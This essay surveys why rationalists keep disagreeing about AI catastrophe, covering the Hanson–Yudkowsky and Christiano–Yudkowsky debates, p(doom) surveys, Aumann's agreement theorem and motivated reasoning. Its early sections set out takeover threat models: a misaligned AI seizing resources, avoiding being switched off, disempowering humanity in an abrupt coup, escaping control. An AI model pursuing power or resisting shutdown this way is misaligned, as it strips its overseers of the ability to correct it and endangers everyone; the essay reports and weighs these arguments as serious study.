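# Why disagreements about AI outcomes persist in the rationalist community

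## Who disagrees, about what, and for how long

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who study how to reason well and try to live by what they learn. It grew around the blog Overcoming Bias and later the website LessWrong. Much of its vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wrote the long series of essays on reasoning that members call the Sequences. In a 2024 survey of LessWrong readers, 41% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

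The community has worried about advanced AI for as long as it has existed. Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000, according to Haggstrom (2013), which makes it older than LessWrong. Related organizations include the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops; Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became a large funder of AI safety work; and the Alignment Research Center of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. The community also has ties to the companies that build AI. Kevin Roose reports in a 2025 New York Times profile, which also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist who became their first major investor. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

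Members try to express their beliefs as probabilities, called credences, and to revise them when they get new evidence. A person's credence before considering a given piece of evidence is their prior. The organizer of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* described the purpose as "raising the sanity waterline", and members treat publicly changing their minds as an achievement.

The dispute has run for nearly two decades, which is awkward given that ideal, especially since many members consider its subject the most important in the world. Ignorance and refusal to talk, the usual explanations for a stubborn quarrel, fit poorly here because the opponents have read the same essays, use the same technical terms and have argued in good faith for hundreds of hours. Robert Aumann also proved that ideal reasoners with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

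### The argument for danger

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every mental task. The case for fearing it begins with how developers make AI systems. They train a modern system on examples and rewards until its behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have a limited understanding of what goes on inside it. The system can therefore end up with goals its makers did not intend, which the field calls misalignment.

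Greater intelligence would not fix this by itself. Yudkowsky uses the term orthogonality for the idea that a mind's capability and its goals are separate, so a system need not become kinder as it becomes smarter. A second idea, instrumental convergence, explains why odd goals could be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so systems with very different goals could all have reason to take control away from people. In the stock example, an AI tasked with making paper clips destroys humanity to get the raw materials.

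The last step concerns power. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a chess game in which a person plays a modern program and loses without coming close to winning. If the comparison is right, humanity gets no second attempt after the first serious failure.

Most people in the community accept at least part of this outline, but they disagree about how likely each step is, how fast events would unfold, and how much researchers could learn and fix along the way.

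### From 2008 to 2026

The first long public dispute took place on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, MIRI's 730-page collection of the exchange, frames the question as whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to design better AI might go from roughly human level to world-dominating within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected any superintelligence to arrive gradually and without central control, with no dramatic advantage for whoever came first, according to a sympathetic writer at Econlib. They debated again, live, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson was still writing on the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's entry on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

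Christiano became Yudkowsky's main opponent in the following decade, and a much closer one. In 2018 he argued that AI's impact would build up smoothly over years, a view that became known as "soft takeoff", in contrast to Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff". In the autumn of 2021 the two debated this in chatrooms with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Christiano argued that the basic technology for general AI already existed in systems such as GPT-3 and needed only steady scaling. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that its arrival would be a surprise and its progress very fast.

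With the mood at MIRI already dark, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He began the post by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Two months later Christiano answered another of Yudkowsky's pessimistic essays with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He listed so many agreements that the gap between them can look narrow from outside. Christiano granted that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that the takeover might look like an abrupt coup, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand. He then set out more than twenty disagreements. In the first, which is probably the most important, he accepted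 that the first critical attempt at alignment has to succeed but argued that researchers can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took their case to the general public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI using anything like present methods, everyone will die. It also started a dispute over tactics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, described a split between MIRI and "incrementalists" who prefer a moderate tone that preserves access to academia, industry and government. He observed that each camp says what it believes and also thinks its own message is better public relations.

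By 2026 much of the argument depended on how hard alignment is. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls this a major crux, the community's word for a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Its author uses a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, a long-unsolved problem in mathematics, to "impossible". Someone who places alignment near the steam engine can expect ordinary engineering to deal with it, while someone who places it near P versus NP has reason to want all frontier development stopped, which is now MIRI's policy. The author places it between the steam engine and Apollo and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is lower than it was five years earlier, mainly because of how today's language models turned out,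 but they still expect the work to finish too late.

### The range of estimates

People in these circles often state their overall view as a p(doom), the probability they assign to AI leading to disaster. They frequently don't say what they count as a disaster.

Yudkowsky's estimate is at the top of the range. Roose's New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. By the time the profile appeared, Yudkowsky had come to dislike giving such estimates and told Roose to "stop making up these numbers."

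Christiano gave several estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out in full. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. Nearly half of that 20% came from causes other than takeover, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in some way within those ten years. He warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

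In a 2025 response to the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the related effective altruism movement, called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1% to 40% as an example. Roose, who is not a rationalist, offered 5% to 10% for "AI catastrophe" and called the figure vibes-based. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent critic of this line of thought, puts the chance at effectively zero.

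These numbers may not measure the same thing. Yudkowsky's figure was about death, MacAskill's was about takeover, and Roose did not say exactly what his covered. Christiano's three answers differ by more than a factor of two, even though his opinion did not change. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80% to 90%, had assumed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50% and was surprised that their estimates were so close.

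Surveys show how opinion is spread between the named extremes. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports how only 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered two questions in 2021 about the probability of AI drastically reducing the value of the future. The medians were 20% and 30%, and MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents, as one reader of the survey results had predicted. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, and both drew on people who had already chosen to work on the risk, so they cannot reveal a trend. They do show that estimates varied widely at both dates, even among people who share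 the worry.

### Soares's attempt to converge

Soares has given the most detailed account of what it is like to try to close the gap. When he joined the field, almost ten years before he wrote it in 2023, he was optimistic. He half hoped that one could shut people in a room for as long as it took and have them come out agreeing. Over the following years he put quite a few hours into trying, mostly with people connected to Open Philanthropy, and he later made a rough estimate of the time:

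| Person | Soares's estimate of hours |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 100 (perhaps as few as 50 or as many as 200) |
| Daniel Dewey | 40 (possibly more than 100) |
| Nick Beckstead | 30 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 20 |
| Tom Davidson | 15 |

He stressed that he had little confidence in these figures, since the conversations were scattered over years and he no longer remembered them clearly. He had tried plain arguing, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges, and live written debate. In his experience, none of them helped resolve long-standing disagreements noticeably faster, and he had seen nobody else do better. By about 2017 he had stopped trying to converge with particular opponents.

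Soares relies heavily on the case of Christiano, whom he considers one of the field's most impressive researchers and who had worked with MIRI and tried hard to understand its views. If hundreds of hours could not bring the two of them to agreement, Soares argued, an extra hour with someone with far less background would achieve very little. He assumes that Christiano is making a mistake somewhere, but he also accepts that Christiano should at least consider that Soares is the entrenched one.

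Soares still saw some use in argument. People told him fairly often that he had convinced them of something, but their views were rarely as far from his as Christiano's, and he could not recall ever convincing such a distant opponent on purpose. He thought an argument built for one opponent would probably fail with that opponent but might still persuade the people listening. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was not a party to these exchanges, fits this pattern. After reading the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that having failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, "the least I can do is update". Soares also allowed that entrenched people make small shifts when they talk across schools of thought, and that these may add up.

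One reader asked how many of the hours with Christiano had followed Double Crux, a CFAR procedure in which two people look for a single question that would change both their minds. The reader also asked whether either man had been able to take breaks of several days to reconsider in private without appearing to concede. The account mentions facilitators but doesn't say how many hours followed any set procedure, so it is weaker evidence against structured methods than against long conversation. A second reader found the total hours surprisingly low for a subject both sides consider the most important in the world. The reply was that other MIRI staff had also put in many hours, and that a thousand hours on one person's opinions would take up much of a working year. One proposal was to stop arguing, publish joint lists of experiments that would favor one side or the other, and wait for the results.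 Another reader reported some success with having one person learn both views thoroughly and try to translate between them.

The sharpest comment came from a reader who argued that a working AI engineer has good reason to ignore a field whose leading figures cannot agree on basic matters and whose theories yield few distinctive predictions. Others replied that slow convergence is normal in a young science with no settled standards for good work. That is a better defense of the researchers' conduct than of anyone's high confidence, because researchers in such a field should expect to discard much of what they now believe.

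The account is one participant's recollection, and it does not record whether or how either man's credences changed over those years. But it does make it hard to explain the disagreement by saying that the two sides never talked.

### Four explanations

People who have tried to account for the persistence of the dispute have offered four main explanations:

- **A failure of rationality.** Bias, pride and loyalty to one's own circle keep people from following the evidence where it leads.
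- **Different models of the world.** The sides start from different linked assumptions about intelligence, technology and institutions, so each can read the same evidence sensibly and come away unmoved.
- **Different definitions of the outcome.** People attach their numbers to different disasters, and part of the disagreement would vanish if they fixed the meaning of the words.
- **A failure of communication.** Advocates leave out steps that their listeners need, or answer positions that their opponents do not hold.

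All four can be partly true, even of the same two people. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, a participant, apparently Christiano, attributed his difficulties with Yudkowsky to moderate differences in how the two think and larger ones in how they communicate.

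## Whether honest reasoners can agree to disagree

Anyone who blames the dispute on irrationality needs some idea of what rational people would do on finding that they disagreed. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, under certain assumptions, they would stop disagreeing even if neither gave the other any reasons. The result is well known among rationalists, and some take it to mean that a lasting dispute proves somebody is reasoning badly. Whether that follows for disputes about AI depends on whether the assumptions hold.

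### What the theorem requires

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people, here Alice and Bob, who estimate the probability of the same event, A. The theorem has three stated conditions:

- Alice and Bob share a prior: before either learned anything, they gave the same probability to every possible state of the world.
- Each updates by Bayes' rule. A person's new estimate, the posterior, is the prior probability of A among the states that the person's information leaves open, divided by the prior probability of all those states.
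- The two posteriors are common knowledge. Both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

If all three hold, Alice and Bob's posteriors are equal, even if they have learned quite different things and never tell each other what they learned.

The proof takes a few lines. Sort the possible states into Alice's cells, where a cell is a group of states that she cannot tell apart, and separately into Bob's. Let P be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them. P consists of whole cells of Alice's, and equally of whole cells of Bob's. Since Alice's posterior is common knowledge, she would give the same number, q₁, in every one of her cells inside P. In each cell, then, the probability of A is q₁ times the probability of the cell, and adding up the cells gives

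p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P).

Adding up Bob's cells in the same way gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P). Both people use the same p, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal. In other words, someone who knew only what is public between Alice and Bob would have to adopt Alice's estimate and, for the same reason, Bob's. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place, and published it "with some diffidence".

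### How an estimate carries evidence

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than it looks, as Aumann showed with a small example. There are four equally likely states, and A is true in states 1 and 4. Alice knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, while Bob knows only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1, so Alice puts the probability of A at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3.

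Each can already work out the other's number. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, and in either case Bob would say 1/3. Bob knows that Alice would say 1/2 whichever cell she was in. Their numbers still differ because they are not common knowledge. Bob cannot exclude state 3, and in state 3 Alice could not exclude state 4, where Bob would be certain of A.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, added a conversation. They proved that if each person has finitely many cells, two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates, and who update on what they hear, must arrive at the same estimate. In the four-state example it takes four announcements:

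| Announcement | What it reveals | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 in either cell | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The state is not 4, or he would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | The state is not 3, or she would now have said 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Nothing further | 1, 2 |

Bob moved from 1/3 to 1/2 without being told what Alice had seen. He inferred it from her keeping the same answer after hearing his. Since Alice never changed her answer, they did not split the difference.

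In exchanges of this kind, unlike in ordinary arguments, neither person can publicly foresee the direction in which the other will disagree next. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, proved this for people with common priors (Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*). For example, after Bob says 1/3, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Alice will answer 1/2 and a one-third chance that she will answer 0. Her expected answer is therefore exactly 1/3, the same as his own.

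The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example closer to everyday argument. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer out of respect for her. Real arguments about AI do not follow this pattern. For years, Soares and Christiano could each have predicted whether the other's next estimate would be higher or lower than their own.

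Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and once this is common knowledge, exchanging more estimates won't help, although they would know the answer for certain if they told each other how their coins had landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases to be rare in their model. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows more generally that near-agreement brings accuracy when each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The coins are the opposite case, since each result is useless without the other. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may be partly like the coins, because they depend both on how training shapes an AI's goals and on how governments would respond, and knowledge of one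 may be worth little without the other. If so, rationalists lose a good deal of information when they exchange p(doom) figures instead of reasons.

### How much talk agreement takes

Aaronson refuted the conjecture he started from, that disagreements persist because real conversations are too short. If two people have a common prior, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for them to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, and each message can be as short as two bits. Surprisingly, this bound does not depend on how much either person knows.

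*Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), gives figures for how much information two such people need to exchange before they nearly agree. After about a thousand bits, or roughly 125 characters of plain text, they have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points. After about a million bits, they have less than a 1% chance of differing by more than one point. Soares and Christiano talked for far longer than it takes to exchange a thousand bits.

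Some long standoffs do fit the theory. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct cases in which two rational people repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite sequence of stated opinions could be the start of a rational exchange, except that if one speaker claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the speakers say 1/4 four times between them and then both jump to 3/4. The published logs of their 2021 conversations are therefore not enough to prove that Yudkowsky or Christiano was irrational. But Aaronson's bound means that long standoffs must be improbable under the shared prior, so they would be unlikely to keep occurring across many pairs of people over many years.

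Aaronson's bound also covers only one quantity at a time, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about many. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, studied agreement among many parties, human and artificial, over many objectives, without assuming that they share a prior. He proved a lower bound on the communication needed for agreement once the number of parties or objectives is large enough. This makes slow progress on the whole AI question easier to excuse, but it is less of an excuse for two people who have spent years on one part of it.

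### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

Cowen and Hanson drew the harshest conclusion from this literature. Their argument begins with two witnesses, John and Mary, who glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes John to be honest and about as capable as she is, she has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If Mary has better eyesight, both of them should give her glimpse more weight. If they disagree about whose eyesight is better, the same reasoning applies, because that is also a question of fact.

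They then showed that this result needs few of Aumann's idealized assumptions. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as they are mutually aware that his is at least as high as hers. They also don't need to be sure of each other's honesty. If each sees only a small chance of deceit or misunderstanding, the gap between their estimates must also be small. They can even be full of biases, provided that each has a "rational core" that allows for the unreliability of the rest of the mind, as a sensible chief executive does with reports from unreliable staff.

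However, the result does not hold when people have different priors, and theorists disagree about which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson therefore asked the easier question of whether people live up to their own standards. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the parties break rules of reasoning they apply to others. They accept that most people sincerely believe what they say in an argument, so "dishonest" here does not mean lying.

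In their account, people break a rule about how to judge their own reasoning. They tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, and they object when others assume the same. Chance gives each person a slightly different first impression of any subject, and these impressions don't converge because each person assumes their own judgment is better. This can happen even when the opinion itself isn't flattering. Someone who believes that everyone will die, for example, might be flattered to think they are among the few people able to see it coming.

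Cowen and Hanson supported this with a rough estimate. They call people meta-rational if they honestly seek the truth, act as if the theory of disagreement were understood, and keep to the standards that most people apply to others. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognize each other, about f²CN/2 pairs should no longer have any self-favoring disagreements. With two billion people, one in ten thousand of them meta-rational, and a hundred long conversations each, that makes a thousand pairs. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from a few cult-like or fan-like relationships where the agreement had a more obvious explanation. They concluded that most people do not fundamentally seek the truth, and that nobody has much reason to think they are an exception.

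Cowen and Hanson thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on their paper. Four years later, Yudkowsky and Hanson began their long public dispute over AI, so at least one of the community's central disagreements was between two people who knew the paper's argument well. Cowen and Hanson had already observed that people who learn the theory keep disagreeing as before.

The weakest step is inferring people's standards from what they criticize. Someone can object when a school administrator favors his own son for an award without accepting a rule against ever trusting one's own reasoning over a critic's. The charge also applies only when the confidence lacks evidence. A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment has some reason to trust that work over a newcomer's first impression, but much less reason when the opponent has also spent ten years on it. The disagreement between Soares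 and Christiano is a hard case of this second kind.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

Critics attack the assumption of common priors more than any other. Aumann adopted the economist John Harsanyi's view that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the assumption problematic in practice, and Aaronson rejects it outright. He gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school. The lessons partly create their priors, so the children are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions.

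Cowen and Hanson reply that if a teacher or a friend caused two people's priors to differ, the priors were still the same before that influence. Tracing the differences back far enough leaves only those present at conception, and DNA has far too little room for opinions on everything that adults argue about. They also argue that a person who thinks the two priors could just as easily have been assigned the other way round has no ground for preferring his own. Aaronson answers that calculating what one would believe under another person's prior is very different from adopting it. In his view, having different priors is a large part of what makes two people different people.

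Differences in priors matter more for AI than for most subjects, because nobody has observed a superintelligence and there is little direct evidence to outweigh the priors. But if the dispute were purely a difference in priors, in the theory's strict sense, it would look different. As Cowen and Hanson point out, Bayesians know one another's priors, so each knows exactly what the other would estimate given the same information. People in the AI dispute often misjudge what others would estimate, as did the reader who was surprised by Christiano's figure for an irreversibly ruined future.

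The condition on common knowledge fails for a more ordinary reason, which is that two people can't have common knowledge of their posteriors unless each has a definite one. Christiano's answers vary from day to day, and Yudkowsky prefers not to give one. Bostrom and colleagues mention the difficulty of making honest estimates common knowledge as a general obstacle. But here the robustness that Cowen and Hanson describe does limit how much disagreement this can excuse. Vague estimates can hide a moderate gap, but they do not explain one as wide as that between Yudkowsky and LeCun.

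Each person must also be sure of how the other reasons. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman weakens each assumption in turn and constructs cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly and commonly know each other's estimates, yet still disagree. They can disagree merely because someone leaves open the possibility that the priors or the updating were different.

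Aumann himself remarked that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic errors in working out their posteriors. *Diverging Opinions* (2012) reports an experiment in which participants discounted information when they had to infer it from other people's actions, but not when they received it directly, which suggests that they doubted other people's decision-making too much. A p(doom) is also indirect information, because someone who hears only "90%" has to trust the reasoning that produced it.

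In theory, limited computing power justifies less disagreement than one might expect. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considered people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot do all the calculations. If their estimates pass some easy consistency tests, they can agree to disagree about the world only if they also agree to disagree, about as much, over their average error. Private information about the world cannot explain that second disagreement, because a person's average error does not depend on which state of the world is the true one. An argument about AI between such people would therefore also be an argument about who makes larger errors on average.

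In practice, computation is still a serious barrier. Aaronson designed a procedure by which limited reasoners could imitate the Bayesian exchange, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion when both tolerances are 10%. No human can hear "70%", list everything the speaker might have seen that would lead to 70%, and revise accordingly. Even the simple case in Aumann's paper is awkward. Two people who start with no idea of a coin's bias each toss it four times. One gets three heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other gets one head and estimates 1/3. Neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, and a single toss could have produced either estimate, so each is tempted to give more weight to the tosses he saw.

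Finally, the two sides must agree on what would count as evidence. In the formal model, this agreement is part of the common prior, which covers every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing a result. Cowen and Hanson limit their theory to disputes in which both sides agree on what would be true in each possible world and disagree only about which world is real. Disputes about AI often don't meet this condition. When a language model behaves well, one person counts it as progress on alignment, while another says it is almost no evidence about a system strong enough to escape control. The formal model also requires a complete list of possible states at the start, and nobody has one for the future of AI. A new argument may raise a possibility to which the listener had never assigned any probability.

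Aumann offered a different explanation for everyday disagreement in a podcast episode hosted by the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2022), saying that people disagree because they are "striving toward a different goal". That might explain the quarrel over whether MIRI should demand a halt to AI development or keep on good terms with the companies, but it explains disagreement about the probability of catastrophe much less well, because two people can want the same future and still give different odds of reaching it.

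### Rationalists on whether the theorem applies to them

The community has argued for years over whether honest reasoners can agree to disagree. Yudkowsky once described pressing a religious man at a party about whether machines could have an emotional life. When the man suggested that they agree to disagree, Yudkowsky replied that Aumann's theorem ruled this out and that at least one of them must be doing something wrong.

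Critics on LessWrong find this absurd, because the man was politely offering to end the conversation and had made no claim about the posteriors of ideal Bayesians. Neither he nor Yudkowsky was an ideal Bayesian. A defender of the theorem replied that the same objection would excuse people from any rule of probability. No human is an ideal Bayesian, yet members still tell one another not to ignore a small piece of evidence against a cherished belief. If they aspire to follow Bayes' rule, the defender argued, they should also aspire to follow its consequences. The critics' best answer is that it makes sense to try to reason more like a Bayesian, but it is a mistake to interpret someone else's words as if a Bayesian had said them.

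The LessWrong post *Aumann-agreement is common* gives a different argument for the theorem's relevance. It argues that most differences of opinion between people who trust each other vanish as soon as someone notices them, so nobody remembers them as disagreements. On this view, the disagreements that last give a misleading picture of disagreement in general, because they are mostly between people with conflicting goals who suspect each other of bias, as in politics. Critics objected that friends who correct each other are just passing on information, which doesn't require a theorem, and that vaguely trusting someone is much weaker than knowing their prior.

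The selection effect is real, but it doesn't explain the disagreements about AI, because many of the people who disagree do trust each other's honesty. A second post, *What is a disagreement you have around AI safety?*, asks readers to send in cases. Its author had met a rationalist who wanted to use the theorem to reduce disagreements about AI safety, and the two tried to work out why it fails there when, in the author's view, it holds up well in many other settings.

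Ignorance of the theorem is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Aaronson was still teaching it in 2015 at SPARC, a summer program in applied rationality for high-school students, in a talk he published as *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. He spoke proudly of Christiano in that talk. The theorem assumes that people have confidence in each other's judgment, and the AI opponents seem to lack that confidence on this one subject.

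### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers debate what a person should do on learning that a peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter, has reached a different conclusion. Their debate does not assume common priors or common knowledge.

David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out their equal shares in their heads, as they have often done before with equal success, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general rule, the equal weight view. It holds that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought, before the disagreement, that you would be right if one arose. For a peer, that is one half. Elga argues that any other policy would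 let people become more confident in their own judgment without evidence. Someone who always sided with his own answer could look back over a hundred disputes, count the friend's supposed errors, and conclude that he was the better judge, even though no one had checked any of the answers. Philosophers call this family of views conciliationism.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view discards the evidence that the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but only one forecaster reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%. Kelly holds that the original evidence still counts alongside the fact that a peer read it differently, so the forecaster who read it correctly may stay closer to 20%. This seems right as an account of what the evidence supports, but it is harder to use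 as advice, because the forecaster who misread the evidence will feel just as entitled to stay put.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a given body of evidence allows only one fully rational response, a claim known as the Uniqueness Thesis. Lederman tests it on scientists who have exchanged views for decades and jurors who have sincerely debated a verdict through a long trial. They know one another's opinions as well as anyone could, and some still disagree. Anyone who accepts both the Uniqueness Thesis and the usual reading of Aumann's theorem seems forced to call some of them irrational. Lederman is reluctant to do so because these people handle evidence as well as humans can, so he questions the theorem's unstated assumptions instead. The more careful participants in the AI dispute resemble his scientists.

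Conciliationism does not necessarily require Yudkowsky and Christiano to meet in the middle either. Elga points out that in disputes like the one over abortion, opponents differ on many connected questions, so each may have reason to think the other is not a peer on the subject. The same could be true of AI. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how suddenly AI will advance and how much researchers can learn from experiments has less reason to give his estimate of doom equal weight. But the same people also disagree about those connected questions, so anyone who downgrades an opponent for his answers to them is again relying on their own answers.

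People on the community's forums often reply that another person's dissent is evidence because it suggests they know a fact or argument that you don't, so an expert who has already examined the opposing arguments may set aside the mere fact that someone dissents. This is reasonable when a critic's whole case is one argument and the expert has found an error in it that the critic would accept on seeing it, because the critic's opinion then adds nothing. The reply also works against critics who have never read the case they reject.

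An expert who dismisses an opponent's reasons as weak is arguing in a circle if the opponent has examined the arguments just as thoroughly, because a capable opponent's dissent gives reason to doubt the expert's ability to tell weak reasons from strong ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky have studied each other's arguments, so this reply would allow both of them to ignore the other, even though at least one is wrong on any question where they contradict each other. Cowen and Hanson make the same point about a person who claims to be in a better frame of mind for judging. The opponent may have information about that as well, and a lasting disagreement over who judges better is as much of a problem as the original disagreement. They suggest looking for outward signs of self-deception, such as an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, but warn that people will pick whichever signs count against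 their opponents.

To avoid circular reasoning, the two sides need a measure of reliability that does not depend on the judgment in dispute. The friends in the restaurant can use a calculator. In the AI dispute, the nearest equivalent is for both sides to write down predictions in advance and agree on how to score them. Even if one side scored perfectly on events of the next few years, the two sides could still disagree about how much evidence that is of its reliability on superintelligence.

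## The case that bias and group loyalty keep the sides apart

People who blame the AI dispute on irrationality usually think that ordinary psychology, and the way a community finds its arguments and members, can keep intelligent, honest people disagreeing for decades even when each of them is trying to be fair.

### Motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda described the basic mechanism in 1990. People who want a conclusion to be true look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they usually give the conclusion up if they can't find one. The wish affects what they search for and how hard they look for flaws. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among the men.

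On this account, motivated reasoning is easiest when evidence is thin and ambiguous, because people can nearly always find a respectable justification for the conclusion they prefer. Forecasts about superintelligence rest on evidence of this kind.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two cognitive scientists, argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. People easily produce arguments for their own side and check them lightly, but they check other people's arguments more carefully. Allies who reason together should therefore become more confident, and opponents who argue should correct each other. The theory fits a community that has spent years developing a shared case, but it fits Soares and Christiano less well, since they had many hours of the kind of argument that ought to help. However, some of the best evidence for the theory comes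 from logic puzzles, where one person who sees the answer can prove it to the rest, and nobody can yet prove how a superintelligence would behave.

### Which arguments and which people a community keeps

A group can also go wrong without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 reasons to expect catastrophe and 500 reasons not to, all equally strong. The members of a forum have found 25 of the 50 and only 5 of the 500. Catastrophe is favored by 83% of the 30 reasons they know, but by only 9% of all 550. A member who reads everything on the forum and weighs each reason fairly will still be badly misled.

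Members could correct for this if they knew what share of each side's arguments they had found. For example, if the 25 arguments they had found on one side were half of those that exist, and the 5 on the other side were 1%, the totals would be 50 and 500. But nobody knows these shares, because nobody can count the arguments that no one has thought of.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) argues that a small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. One of his colleagues at the forecasting group Samotsvety compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the odds at one in a million will probably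 go and do something else. If asked for their reasons, they would give poor ones because they had hardly worked on them.

The usual way of answering doubters makes this worse. Sempere had heard advocates say that every newcomer rejects their theory for a different reason, and that they can win each one over, but only by discussing that person's objection. Each newcomer raises one or two objections, and the community can draw on all the replies it has accumulated. Nobody considers the objections together to judge how strong they are as a group.

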